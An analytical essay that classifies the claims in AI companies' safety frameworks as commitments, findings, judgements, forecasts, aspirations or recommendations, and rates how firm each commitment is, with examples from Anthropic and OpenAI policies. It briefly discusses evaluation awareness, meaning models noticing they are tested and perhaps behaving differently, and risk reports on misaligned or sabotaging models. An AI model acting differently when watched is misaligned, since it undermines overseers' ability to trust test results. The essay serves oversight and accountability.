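# Grading the strength of claims in AI companies' safety frameworks

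## What is in an AI company's safety framework, and why does the kind of statement matter?

A safety framework is a company's published policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its most capable AI models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), catastrophic risk covers existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. The dangers that frameworks most often address are a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, one that automates cyberattacks, and one that does AI research at the level of human experts and so speeds up AI development.

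AI companies write their own safety frameworks and, for the most part, judge whether they have followed them. Outside readers have little to go on besides the wording, which is hard to assess because a single page can contain a promise, a test result, an opinion about the size of a risk and a hope for the future, all in the same tone and usually beginning with "we".

### Where the frameworks came from

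METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one that September. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dates its first version to December 2023 (OpenAI, 2025). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver.

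California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all build partly on these frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI. Some of what began as voluntary policy therefore now has legal force.

Companies also revise their frameworks often. Anthropic's version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, is the ninth in under three years, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's version 2 dates from April 2025. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Google DeepMind's framework was at version 3.0 when METR surveyed it in December 2025, along with Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*. Any quotation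 from one of these documents needs a version and a date, because a later version may drop the quoted sentence within a few months.

### The documents around the framework

Anthropic has the fullest set of documents, so the purpose of each is easiest to see there. The framework sets rules for the others.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap sits below it and lists what Anthropic wants to achieve in security, safeguards against misuse, policy and alignment (getting models to have the aims their developers intend). Anthropic describes these as "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress" and says they are not hard commitments. It hopes that publishing the goals will push several teams to do difficult work that commercial priorities would otherwise crowd out.

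A system card is published with a new model and describes its test results and safeguards. A risk report covers more. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, stating how large it thinks the risks are from its current models, including some that only its staff use, and why. It must also explain whether it thinks the benefits justify those risks. Williams and Freund, writing in early 2026, knew of no other leading company that set out its reasons for going ahead in such a structured way.

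There is also outside review, in which people with no financial stake in Anthropic read a fuller version of the risk report and publish their criticisms, including whether they agree with the company's redactions. Anthropic is working "toward a practice" of such review, but has bound itself to it in only two cases. The first is when a report covers a model that has passed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version is too heavily redacted for an outsider to assess. The second is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in the company's governance, asks for it.

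Besides the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy the Californian and European rules. Its definition of a severe risk includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a far lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. So if OpenAI calls a risk acceptable, a reader needs to know which document it is applying.

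A newer item is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them "an aspirational north star" and offers early guidelines for what they should contain.

### If this capability, then this safeguard

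Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that should trigger stronger safeguards or further analysis. Nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey have them.

In OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give meaningful help to a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The baseline is a novice with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, so a model that only repeats what a search engine already offered would not count. If a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI requires tighter security and will not release the model until its protections against misuse meet a matching standard. A model would reach the higher "Critical" threshold if, for instance, it enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen.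 OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

Other companies use the same device under other names. Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels, each defined as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm. Meta starts with a catastrophic scenario and asks whether a model would uniquely enable it. In the version METR surveyed, Meta writes that it will stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk.

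Anthropic's original policy matched each capability level with a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, and the company committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the pause. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic argued that a company that pauses alone falls behind less careful competitors, and that a rule with severe consequences gives a company a motive not to admit that a model has crossed a threshold. The current version still lists the thresholds, alongside one column for what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay development in certain situations that depend on its competitors, such as when it has a clear lead with a very capable model.

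A company that makes an if-then promise can keep it and still misjudge its model, because whether the model meets the "if" condition is a matter of opinion. In February 2026 Anthropic's policy required a written case about misalignment risks (the risks from a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) once a model could automate a certain amount of AI research. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold. In the same log entry, Anthropic (2026) conceded that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, under a separate promise it had made a few months before.

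OpenAI has faced the same difficulty. By 18 August 2026 it had concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it had paused work on the model. On 1 September, after further tests, it decided that Astra had reached the threshold. No single test score settles such a question. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI calls the decision "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and adds that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold only because it could not rule this out, without direct evidence that the model had reached it. A reader therefore cannot tell from the statement "the model has reached the threshold" alone whether OpenAI had substantial evidence or was simply unable to rule it out.

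### Three sentences that look alike

In its current policy, Anthropic writes, "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." A few pages earlier, it writes of its proposals for the industry, "We will strive to advance these recommendations". In *Path to Astra*, its announcement of 1 September, OpenAI writes, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold".

The sentence about risk reports is a commitment, a statement that binds its author to a future act. If seven months pass without a report, Anthropic has broken it, and anyone can check. Adding "strive to" after "we will" produces an aspiration, a statement of what the author wants or aims for. Anthropic would still have told the truth if the recommendations came to nothing. It could fail to try, but it is hard to see how an outsider would find out. OpenAI's sentence about Astra is a judgement, a conclusion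 that the author draws from evidence but that no single measurement settles. A judgement can be right or wrong but can't be kept or broken, so the useful thing to ask for is the evidence. A judgement also differs from a finding, which rests directly on an observation or measurement that could have come out otherwise, such as the share of test questions a model answered correctly.

Confusing these has damaged trust in Anthropic. The company used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Many people took that as binding, although an escape clause let the company loosen its restrictions in some circumstances. When Anthropic removed the commitment language in February 2026, some of them lost trust in its other commitments too. Williams and Freund are fairly sympathetic to the change, but they still hold that Anthropic gave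 the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

Different kinds of statement can appear within a few lines of each other, as they do in the row of Anthropic's current table on known types of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic "will maintain or improve on" its existing protections, which is a commitment. It also expects to keep meeting the standard it recommends to the industry, "although we cannot make guarantees", which is a forecast. The next column gives that standard, which says a developer "should make a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm through its models. This is a recommendation to all developers and isn't binding. Someone skimming the row could easily think Anthropic had promised to make that argument, which is the most ambitious of the three statements.

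### How likely, and how sure

Judgements are also difficult because they vary in both likelihood and confidence, which ordinary English doesn't clearly separate. Likelihood is how probable something is, and confidence is how well founded the judgement is, given the quality of the evidence and how consistent it is.

Suppose one coin has come up heads in half of 10,000 tosses, while another has never been examined and may be weighted toward either side. A sensible person would put the chance of heads on the next toss at 50% for both coins, but would base the first estimate on the 10,000 tosses and the second on ignorance.

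Suppose each coin now lands heads ten times in a row. The estimate for the well-tested coin barely moves, to about 50.05%. For the coin from the pocket, someone who began by treating every degree of weighting as equally probable should now put the chance of another head at 11 in 12, or about 92%. Low confidence in an estimate means that new evidence could soon change it a lot.

Company documents contain many statements of likelihood. One heading in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, reads "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Roughly, this means that the company's models are very unlikely to have seriously wrong aims that affect all their behaviour and that nobody has noticed. "Very unlikely" gives the reader a rough probability, but not how well the evidence supports it. The report's limitations bear on that question. Another heading there reads "Evaluation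 awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to notice that it is being tested. If models notice more often than Anthropic thinks, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence about how they behave the rest of the time. A reader who takes this seriously need not conclude that such misalignment is likely, but should be less confident in the original estimate.

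A company that writes "confidence" may not mean it in this sense. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) at least as good as the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company wrote, "We have moderate confidence that we can achieve this goal". That could mean a chance of perhaps 60 or 70%, or that the estimate itself was shaky. Anthropic's explanation fits both readings, since it had a technical path that it believed should succeed, but this was a research problem and progress might be hard to predict. Anthropic completed the goal on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early, but this doesn't show which it meant, because a single success is compatible with almost any odds.

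## How can a reader tell a commitment from a finding or an aspiration?

Philosophers of language have distinguished promises from reports since the 1950s, and their method works on company documents with little change. It starts with J. L. Austin's 1955 Harvard lectures, published as *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). Austin noticed that many ordinary statements perform an action instead of describing something. Someone who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" makes a bet by saying so, provided the other person accepts. People make promises in the same way, by saying "I promise."

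Austin also described how such acts go wrong. A passer-by who smashes a bottle on a ship and shouts a name has not named the ship, because the passer-by has no authority to name it. Someone who promises insincerely, however, has still made a promise, though they have abused the practice of promising. A company's promise therefore binds it, at least morally, even if its managers never meant to keep it, so a reader can recognize a commitment without knowing what they were thinking.

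Austin later decided that stating a fact is also an act, which undermined his division between saying and doing. John Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), instead sorted utterances largely by direction of fit: a speaker who asserts something tries to make the words match the world, while a speaker who promises something undertakes to make the world match the words.

Searle borrowed an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man walks round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows, writing down whatever the man buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if butter is on both lists and the basket holds margarine, the shopper has bought the wrong thing and fixes the mistake by changing what's in the basket, while the detective has written the wrong thing and fixes it by changing his list.

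"We encrypt our models" is a finding, and "we will encrypt our models" is a commitment. Anthropic had committed to a three-month deadline for its evaluations, and in 2024 it finished one round three days late. It admitted the lapse, and in its next policy lengthened the interval to six months, on the grounds that hurried tests were worse tests. The new rule may well be better, but it only changes what will count as a miss in future, so the 2024 round still missed its deadline.

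### Two tests

To apply direction of fit, a reader can ask of any sentence what observation would show it to be false, and what the company would have to do, or fail to do, to break it.

A company's report that a model scored 62% on a test is a finding, because a log showing 58% would prove it false but nothing the company does afterwards can break it. A promise can usually be both broken and proved false. An overdue risk report, for example, would break Anthropic's promise and also prove "we will publish" wrong as a prediction. It is therefore best to check first whether the company could break the claim, and to consider whether the claim could be proved false only if the company couldn't break it.

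Some sentences fail both tests. Near the end of its policy, Anthropic writes that mitigating the risks from its models "is a top priority for us". A company can have several top priorities, and it is hard to think of a budget or decision that would contradict the sentence. An aspiration has more content, because it names a goal and people could tell if the company achieved it. When Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024, it said it aimed to implement the framework by early 2025. Missing that date would have been a planning failure, but it would not have made the statement false or broken a promise.

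Strictly speaking, "we aim to" is false if nobody at the company has that aim, and a whistleblower with the right emails might be able to prove it. Austin grouped "I intend" with "I promise", though he doubted that they really belonged together. For a reader who has only the published document, the practical answer is to apply the two tests to acts and facts and leave out states of mind.

### Six kinds of statement

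Most statements in these documents fall into one of six kinds. Sorting them only into commitments, findings and aspirations would leave out statements such as "the risk is low" or "we expect to", as well as advice to other companies.

| Kind | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | "Model weights are protected through encryption" (OpenAI) | An inspection shows that it was untrue |
| Judgement | "Expected harm from known misalignment is low" (Anthropic) | The evidence points the other way |
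| Forecast | "We expect to continuously meet the criteria" (Anthropic) | Events turn out differently |
| Commitment | "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" (Anthropic) | The company does not do it |
| Aspiration | "We will strive to advance these recommendations" (Anthropic) | The goal goes unmet, with no visible breach |
| Recommendation | "A frontier developer should make a strong argument" (Anthropic) | It is bad advice, or nobody follows it |

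Descriptions of safeguards already in place are findings, though they are easy to mistake for policy. The line about encryption in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework appears among rules and reads like one, but an inspector could find it false today, which isn't possible with a rule about the future. It also doesn't commit OpenAI to anything next year. Nearby, OpenAI writes that its approach to security "ensures" that it can advance AI while keeping its critical assets confidential. That is a judgement, because no single inspection could establish it.

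Companies sometimes also use "finding" for judgements. Anthropic's August risk report opens with an "Executive summary of findings", but many of the report's claims are judgements. One is "Threat modeling is sufficient", which means roughly that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. The claim may be right, but measurement alone can't establish it, so a reader needs to see the argument for it.

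A company's forecasts about its own conduct are the easiest claims to mistake for promises. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no models at the Critical level and that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026. Two weeks later it announced that Astra had reached Critical. The forecast appears to have been wrong, and a reader may fairly trust OpenAI's forecasts a little less. But OpenAI didn't break a promise, as it would have if it had written "we will update" instead of "we expect to".

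Decisions about thresholds need separate treatment because they both make a claim about a model and change its status. Searle noticed that an umpire who calls a runner out makes a claim that could be mistaken, about whether the ball arrived first, and also makes the runner out in the game. Similarly, when OpenAI announced that Astra was the first model it was "designating at this level", it made a judgement about Astra's abilities and gave the model a status that leads to stronger safeguards.

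Anthropic defines a model as "highly capable" if the company concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Under this definition, a model that had crossed the threshold would not be "highly capable" until Anthropic reached that conclusion. The duty to seek outside review depends on the label, so it also depends on Anthropic's conclusion.

### Sentences from Anthropic's current policy

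Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy has examples of all six kinds, often with more than one in the same sentence. Anthropic writes of the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, "These are not hard commitments but rather public goals". Without that statement, a Roadmap entry that begins "We will" would look like a promise. But the same sentence ends with a promise that Anthropic "will openly grade" its progress. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic also commits to give updates on whether it met its goals and to discuss any failures in its risk reports. It could therefore miss every goal in the Roadmap without breaking its policy, as long as it disclosed the failures.

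The plainest commitment in the document is the promise of a risk report every three to six months, though what a report must cover is less clear. It must include all of Anthropic's public models and any internal model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research. Other internal models must be included only if Anthropic has determined that they could pose risks significantly greater than those in earlier reports. Outsiders can easily check that a report came out on time, but it is much harder to check that it covered every model it should have.

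Anthropic says of the standard it recommends to the industry on known types of chemical and biological weapons, "We expect to continuously meet the criteria in the right column". It won't guarantee this forecast, because attackers keep adapting. But "continuously" also implies that Anthropic already meets the criteria, and the disclaimer doesn't cover that judgement about the present. If a researcher showed tomorrow that the safeguards were easy to get round, Anthropic could not fairly reply that it had never guaranteed anything.

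In the row on misaligned systems, Anthropic expects to "continually be able to meet" the criteria. The additional words may be an accident of drafting, but taken literally, they mean Anthropic is forecasting only that it will be able to meet the criteria, not that it will meet them. The disclaimer also has a different reason here, which is that future systems may get better at detecting and manipulating tests. That is more worrying than adaptive attackers, because Anthropic might still believe it met the criteria after it had stopped meeting them.

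Anthropic also promises to "maintain or improve on" its current protections, called ASL-3, and in the same sentence lists what they include. One item is classifier guards (AI systems that screen what goes into and comes out of a model) at least as robust as the company's first version. The list is a finding about what is running now, even though it appears within a promise about the future. If it were wrong, Anthropic would be promising to maintain protections it didn't have.

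Anthropic makes a less obvious commitment about the safeguards it describes in its risk reports. It will either keep its practices in line with the description or track and report noteworthy changes. A description alone is a finding that may go out of date without anyone noticing. The commitment obliges Anthropic to say when the description no longer holds, but not to keep the safeguard.

The next sentence says "We should make a strong attempt to ensure" that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. Elsewhere in the policy, "should" mostly introduces advice to others, as when Anthropic writes that different countries "should attempt to harmonize their governance". Anthropic can't break a recommendation to governments, but here it is addressing itself, and making a change without trying to assess the effect on risk would go against what it wrote. The wording falls somewhere between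 a commitment and an aspiration, so careful readers could classify it differently.

### Where the verbs mislead

"Will" is the word readers most often take as a promise. At the threshold for automating AI research, Anthropic lists several things under the words "We will", including the jailbreak-finding project that it called a goal in its Roadmap. A footnote to the policy describes the whole column containing this list as a summary of "commitments", while the introduction describes the column's contents as plans that the company expects to achieve.

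Williams and Freund sort the February version of the policy into unilateral commitments, recommendations for the industry and non-binding goals. They place these items among the commitments, but describe Anthropic as committing to "pursue" the goals. That is probably the most sensible reading, and it means Anthropic would breach the commitment by abandoning the project but not by trying and failing. The target also differs slightly between the documents. Under the Roadmap, the internal team only has to match the outsiders in the reward programme, whereas under the policy it has to beat them.

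An older example is harder to classify. In October 2024, Anthropic published a long account of the safeguards it was planning. The account repeatedly says what "will" be done, but Anthropic introduced it as "non-binding descriptions". The security section is a list of instructions, such as installing honeypots (decoys for attackers, including fake model weights). Anthropic said many of the measures were already in place but did not mark which, so a reader cannot tell from the wording whether a given item is a finding or a plan.

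OpenAI often uses the present tense for rules. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI writes that if the remaining risks are too high, "the model is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented". This could be a description of what OpenAI does or a promise about what it will do. OpenAI (2026) introduced the document at publication as an explanation of how its practices align with the law, which suggests a description. But a company that writes down how it decides on releases, in a document meant to satisfy regulators, invites people to rely on it. The difference would show only if OpenAI changed its practice, which would make a description outdated but would break a promise.

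The Preparedness Framework states a clearer commitment: "We won't deploy these very capable models until we've built safeguards". OpenAI would break it by releasing such a model with no safeguards at all. But the rest of the sentence requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. An outsider who thinks the safeguards are too weak can dispute OpenAI's judgement, but can't easily show that it broke a promise. One early critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complained that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it mostly gives no level of assurance that safeguards must reach. That goes a bit far as a classification, but the missing level of assurance is a good reason to call the commitment weak.

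"Should" can also leave unclear who is meant to act. In September OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a company continues a frontier reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards). This wording leaves open whether the requirement would come from a government, an industry body or OpenAI's own management. The sentence is only a recommendation, though someone skimming the page could think OpenAI had adopted the requirement.

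Readers misread "aim" less often, but the misreading can matter a great deal. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that it aims to share information with government authorities when a model has reached one of its Critical Capability Levels and poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety. If it found such a model and told no government, it would not have broken a commitment, based on that wording alone.

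"Strive" is usually as weak as it sounds, and it can apply to goals other than safety. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the committee that reviews safeguards, "will strive" to recommend measures that are as "non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing risk. Readers can sometimes check part of the effort. Anthropic says it will strive not to make a Roadmap goal less ambitious simply because it couldn't reach it. It keeps old Roadmaps online, so anyone can see whether a goal got easier, though only the company knows why.

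### Can this sorting be done reliably?

Julia Bingler, Mathias Kraus, Markus Leippold and Nicolas Webersinke have tried something similar with corporate climate reports. They built ClimateBERT, a language model trained on climate-related text, and in *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking* (2022) they used it to study companies that had publicly backed a voluntary standard for reporting climate risk. They concluded that the backing was mostly cheap talk and that the companies tended to disclose the information that mattered least.

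Their later study, *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives, Corporate Emissions, and Reputation Risk* (2024), is closer to the problem here. People first labelled sample paragraphs from company reports on two points: whether the paragraph was about climate commitments or actions, and whether it was specific. The team trained the model on those labels and ran it over the annual reports of large companies in the MSCI World share index. Each company got a Cheap Talk Index:

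Cheap Talk Index = non-specific commitment paragraphs ÷ all commitment paragraphs

A company with 40 commitment paragraphs, 30 of them vague, would score 0.75. Higher scores were associated with faster growth in emissions and more negative news coverage. This is only a correlation, but it is encouraging because mostly random labels would be unlikely to correlate with anything outside the text.

The model's labels don't always match the human ones, and answering two questions gives it more chances to be wrong. A classifier that was right 80% of the time on each question, with independent errors, would get both right for only 64% of paragraphs. An average over a long annual report can still be useful at that error rate, but a verdict on a single sentence in a safety framework would be too unreliable.

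The climate method would also blur some of the most important distinctions here. It puts commitments and actions in one class, so a promise to cut emissions gets the same label as a report that they were cut. It labels whole paragraphs, but a single table cell from Anthropic can contain a promise, a finding and a forecast. Specific goals also aren't always binding. Anthropic's goal for finding jailbreaks had a deadline, a target and a way of measuring success, so it would presumably count as specific, but the company had said it was not a hard commitment.

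Only a dozen or so frameworks exist, so people can sort the sentences by hand. They should check each other's work, but the percentage of sentences they agree on can overstate how reliable their labels are. If two readers each label 90% of sentences as commitments, they would agree on 82% by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 85%, they have done little better than chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, would be (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17.

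Readers will probably agree on how to classify sentences that give a date and name an act, and disagree about present-tense rules and promises to try. Specialists disagree too. Williams and Freund note a continuing debate about how strong Anthropic's old pause commitment ever was. A fixed procedure won't remove such disagreements, but it makes it easier to see where two readers began to disagree.

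### A short procedure

1. Split the sentence into separate claims, and sort each one on its own.
2. Look in the introduction, footnotes and nearby text for anything that changes the claim's status, such as "non-binding" or "not hard commitments".
3. Ask who is supposed to act. If it is other companies or governments, the claim is a recommendation.
4. Ask what the company could do, or fail to do, that would break the claim. If there is such an act and the company has not disclaimed the obligation, the claim is a commitment. Write the act down.
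5. If nothing would break it, ask what would show it to be false. A claim about the future is a forecast. A claim about the present or past is a finding if an observation could settle it, and a judgement if someone has to weigh the evidence.
6. If nothing would break it or show it to be false, it is an aspiration if it names a goal that people could recognise on reaching it. Otherwise it has no checkable content.
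7. If two readings survive, record both, and rely only on the weaker one.

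## What makes a commitment firm or weak?

A commitment's firmness is how hard it would be for a company to avoid it without visibly breaking it. Anthropic has promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. It has also promised to delay development in some circumstances if it is clearly ahead of its competitors. The second promise is less firm because Anthropic could get out of it much more easily, and outsiders might never know.

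### The parts of a commitment

Firmness depends on nine things, and a reader can check each one separately.

| Part | Firmer | Weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | "We will", or a named officer | "Developers should", or nobody in particular |
| What act | Publishing, halting, notifying | Considering, prioritising |
| Trigger | A date or a public event | An opinion about a model |
| Deadline | Days counted from something outsiders can see | "As soon as feasible", or none |
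| Standard | A level that someone can measure | "Sufficient", "strong" |
| Exceptions | None, or a short closed list | Whatever the company thinks relevant |
| Who decides that the trigger has been met | Someone outside the company | The company |
| Who may change the text | Someone outside must agree | Management alone |
| What follows a breach | A penalty or an automatic public notice | Nothing specified |

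A clause can look strict and still have a weak part. For example, Anthropic promises to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model used only by its staff could pose certain risks well beyond those it has already analysed in public. The deadline is short, but the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes the determination, so it could take four months to reach that determination and still publish on time.

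The companies also decide for themselves whether most triggers have been met. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The same officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation".

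Changing Anthropic's policy takes more people. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and log the differences, but it doesn't have to give advance notice. In principle, Anthropic could extend a deadline on the day it falls due.

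Neither company names a penalty for a breach. Both promise to investigate reports from staff and take "proportional corrective action". Anthropic will tell its board about a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, and "may" tell the public. About once a year it pays an outside party to check whether it followed its main procedures, though it doesn't promise to publish the result. Legislation can add penalties for breaking some of these promises.

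### A firmness scale

A company needs only one way out of a commitment, so a clause is only as firm as its weakest part. Averaging the parts would hide that weakness. The scale below therefore grades a clause by its easiest way out and by whether anyone outside the company would see the company use it.

| Level | Definition |
|---|---|
| 4: locked | Outsiders can see whether the company kept the promise, and the company can't change or cancel it alone |
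| 3: firm | Outsiders can see whether the act was due and whether the company did it. The only way out is to change the text in public |
| 2: qualified | The company decides whether the act is due, or whether it was good enough, but must publish reasons that outsiders can dispute |
| 1: weak | The company decides whether the act is due, or whether it was good enough, and need not tell anyone outside |
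| 0: no commitment | Nothing the company could do, or fail to do, would break it |

A company that writes its own framework can rewrite it, so nothing in such a document reaches level 4 unless a law or contract backs it. The scale also doesn't measure whether a promise is worth having, so a firm promise to publish something useless could still get a high grade.

Anthropic's promise of a risk report every three to six months is at level 3 because the reports are due on a schedule, they are public, and there are no exceptions. The commitments about the reports' contents are less firm. Anthropic must explain its reasoning about each threat, which outsiders can dispute, so that part is at level 2. Its choice of which internal models to cover is mostly at level 1, because outsiders don't know what models it has.

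### Promises that depend on competitors

Some of Anthropic's commitments apply only if its competitors are in a certain position. The strongest of these applies only if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a model that it considers capable of automating AI research, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". In that case, Anthropic will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

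Anthropic would probably struggle to get that evidence, because its rivals keep their unreleased work secret. If it had four serious rivals and was 90% sure of its lead over each, with independent errors, it would be only about 66% sure that it led all four. The delay is also easier to end than to start, because starting it requires clear evidence of a lead, but it can stop once Anthropic no longer *believes* it has a significant lead. The company doesn't promise to announce that the situation has arisen. This commitment is at level 1, and Anthropic calls the whole group "necessarily high-level and limited".

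A related promise covers the opposite situation, in which every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay if it can't. The promise doesn't apply if even one of those competitors lacks a strong argument. Anthropic also promises a "significant effort" to match any single safeguard that works much better than its own, if doing so would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor. It doesn't commit to delaying anything for this. Williams and Freund welcomed that last promise because it gives companies a reason to copy each other's improvements.

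OpenAI's competitor clause instead lets the company lower its safeguards. The clause is in the April 2025 framework, which OpenAI still linked to in September 2026. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, it may relax its own requirements on three conditions. It must judge that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, admit the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer while sharing information to prove it.

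The public admission puts this clause at level 2 and makes it firmer than Anthropic's promise to delay. The other two conditions are less reassuring than they look, because it is easy to be more protective than a developer with no safeguards, and once a careless release has raised the overall risk, each further company adds relatively little. Suppose the release raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1% to 5%, and five other companies then relax their safeguards, adding 0.2 percentage points each. Each could call its own share small, but together they would add 1 percentage point, as much as the entire risk before the release.

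OpenAI can also take competitors into account without using this clause. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient for a release, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments". The clause's three conditions don't apply to that decision, so a competitor's carelessness could lead OpenAI to accept weaker safeguards without a specific announcement. Anthropic is stricter. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

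OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level doesn't depend on competitors, but it is weak because outsiders can't check whether OpenAI has kept it. OpenAI promises disclosures only for major deployments, not when a halt begins or ends. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) raised the possibility that Astra was at the Critical level, and on 3 September OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's broad release. These dates don't show a breach. The duty to halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" good enough safeguards, which it may have done in August, though a separate rule requires safeguards to be in place during development.

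| Commitment | Easiest way out | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: risk report every 3–6 months | Change the policy in public | 3 |
| OpenAI: safeguards before releasing a High model | Call weak safeguards sufficient, and publish the reasoning | 2 |
| OpenAI: lower safeguards only on three conditions | Judge that the added risk is small, and announce the change | 2 |
| Anthropic: analysis within 30 days of finding a riskier internal model | Put off the finding | 1 |
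| OpenAI: halt development at Critical | Decide that the specified safeguards are good enough | 1 |
| Anthropic: delay if clearly ahead | Stop believing that the lead is significant | 1 |

### What Anthropic's 2026 rewrite changed

Anthropic's promise to pause had an exception from the start. In the 2023 version, according to Williams and Freund, the company could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, in October 2024, made the exception much wider. Anthropic could now loosen its restrictions if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that in that situation it would invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

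The old policy was still demanding in other ways. Under version 2.2, in force from May 2025, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it couldn't, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" and apply stronger safeguards. Once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks from misalignment to acceptable levels. A model that dramatically sped up AI progress would require at least enough security to stop governments from stealing it.

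Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published on 24 February 2026, kept the company's existing safeguards and turned most of the harder future requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. These recommendations include protection against theft by governments and the written case, which has become a "strong argument" at a higher threshold, though Anthropic's risk reports may contain some of the same analysis. Ambitious security research became a goal in the Roadmap. Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from the policy without explaining why.

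Anthropic also used to start with strong written safeguards, which it could lower if competitors lagged behind. Now it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Because the lead requires clear evidence, Anthropic now tends to be free to continue when the evidence is in doubt.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all developers held back, but each has reason not to hold back alone. The total risk from AI depends on every developer. If one company pauses and the others carry on, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up the promise before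 it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

### Was it right to drop the promise?

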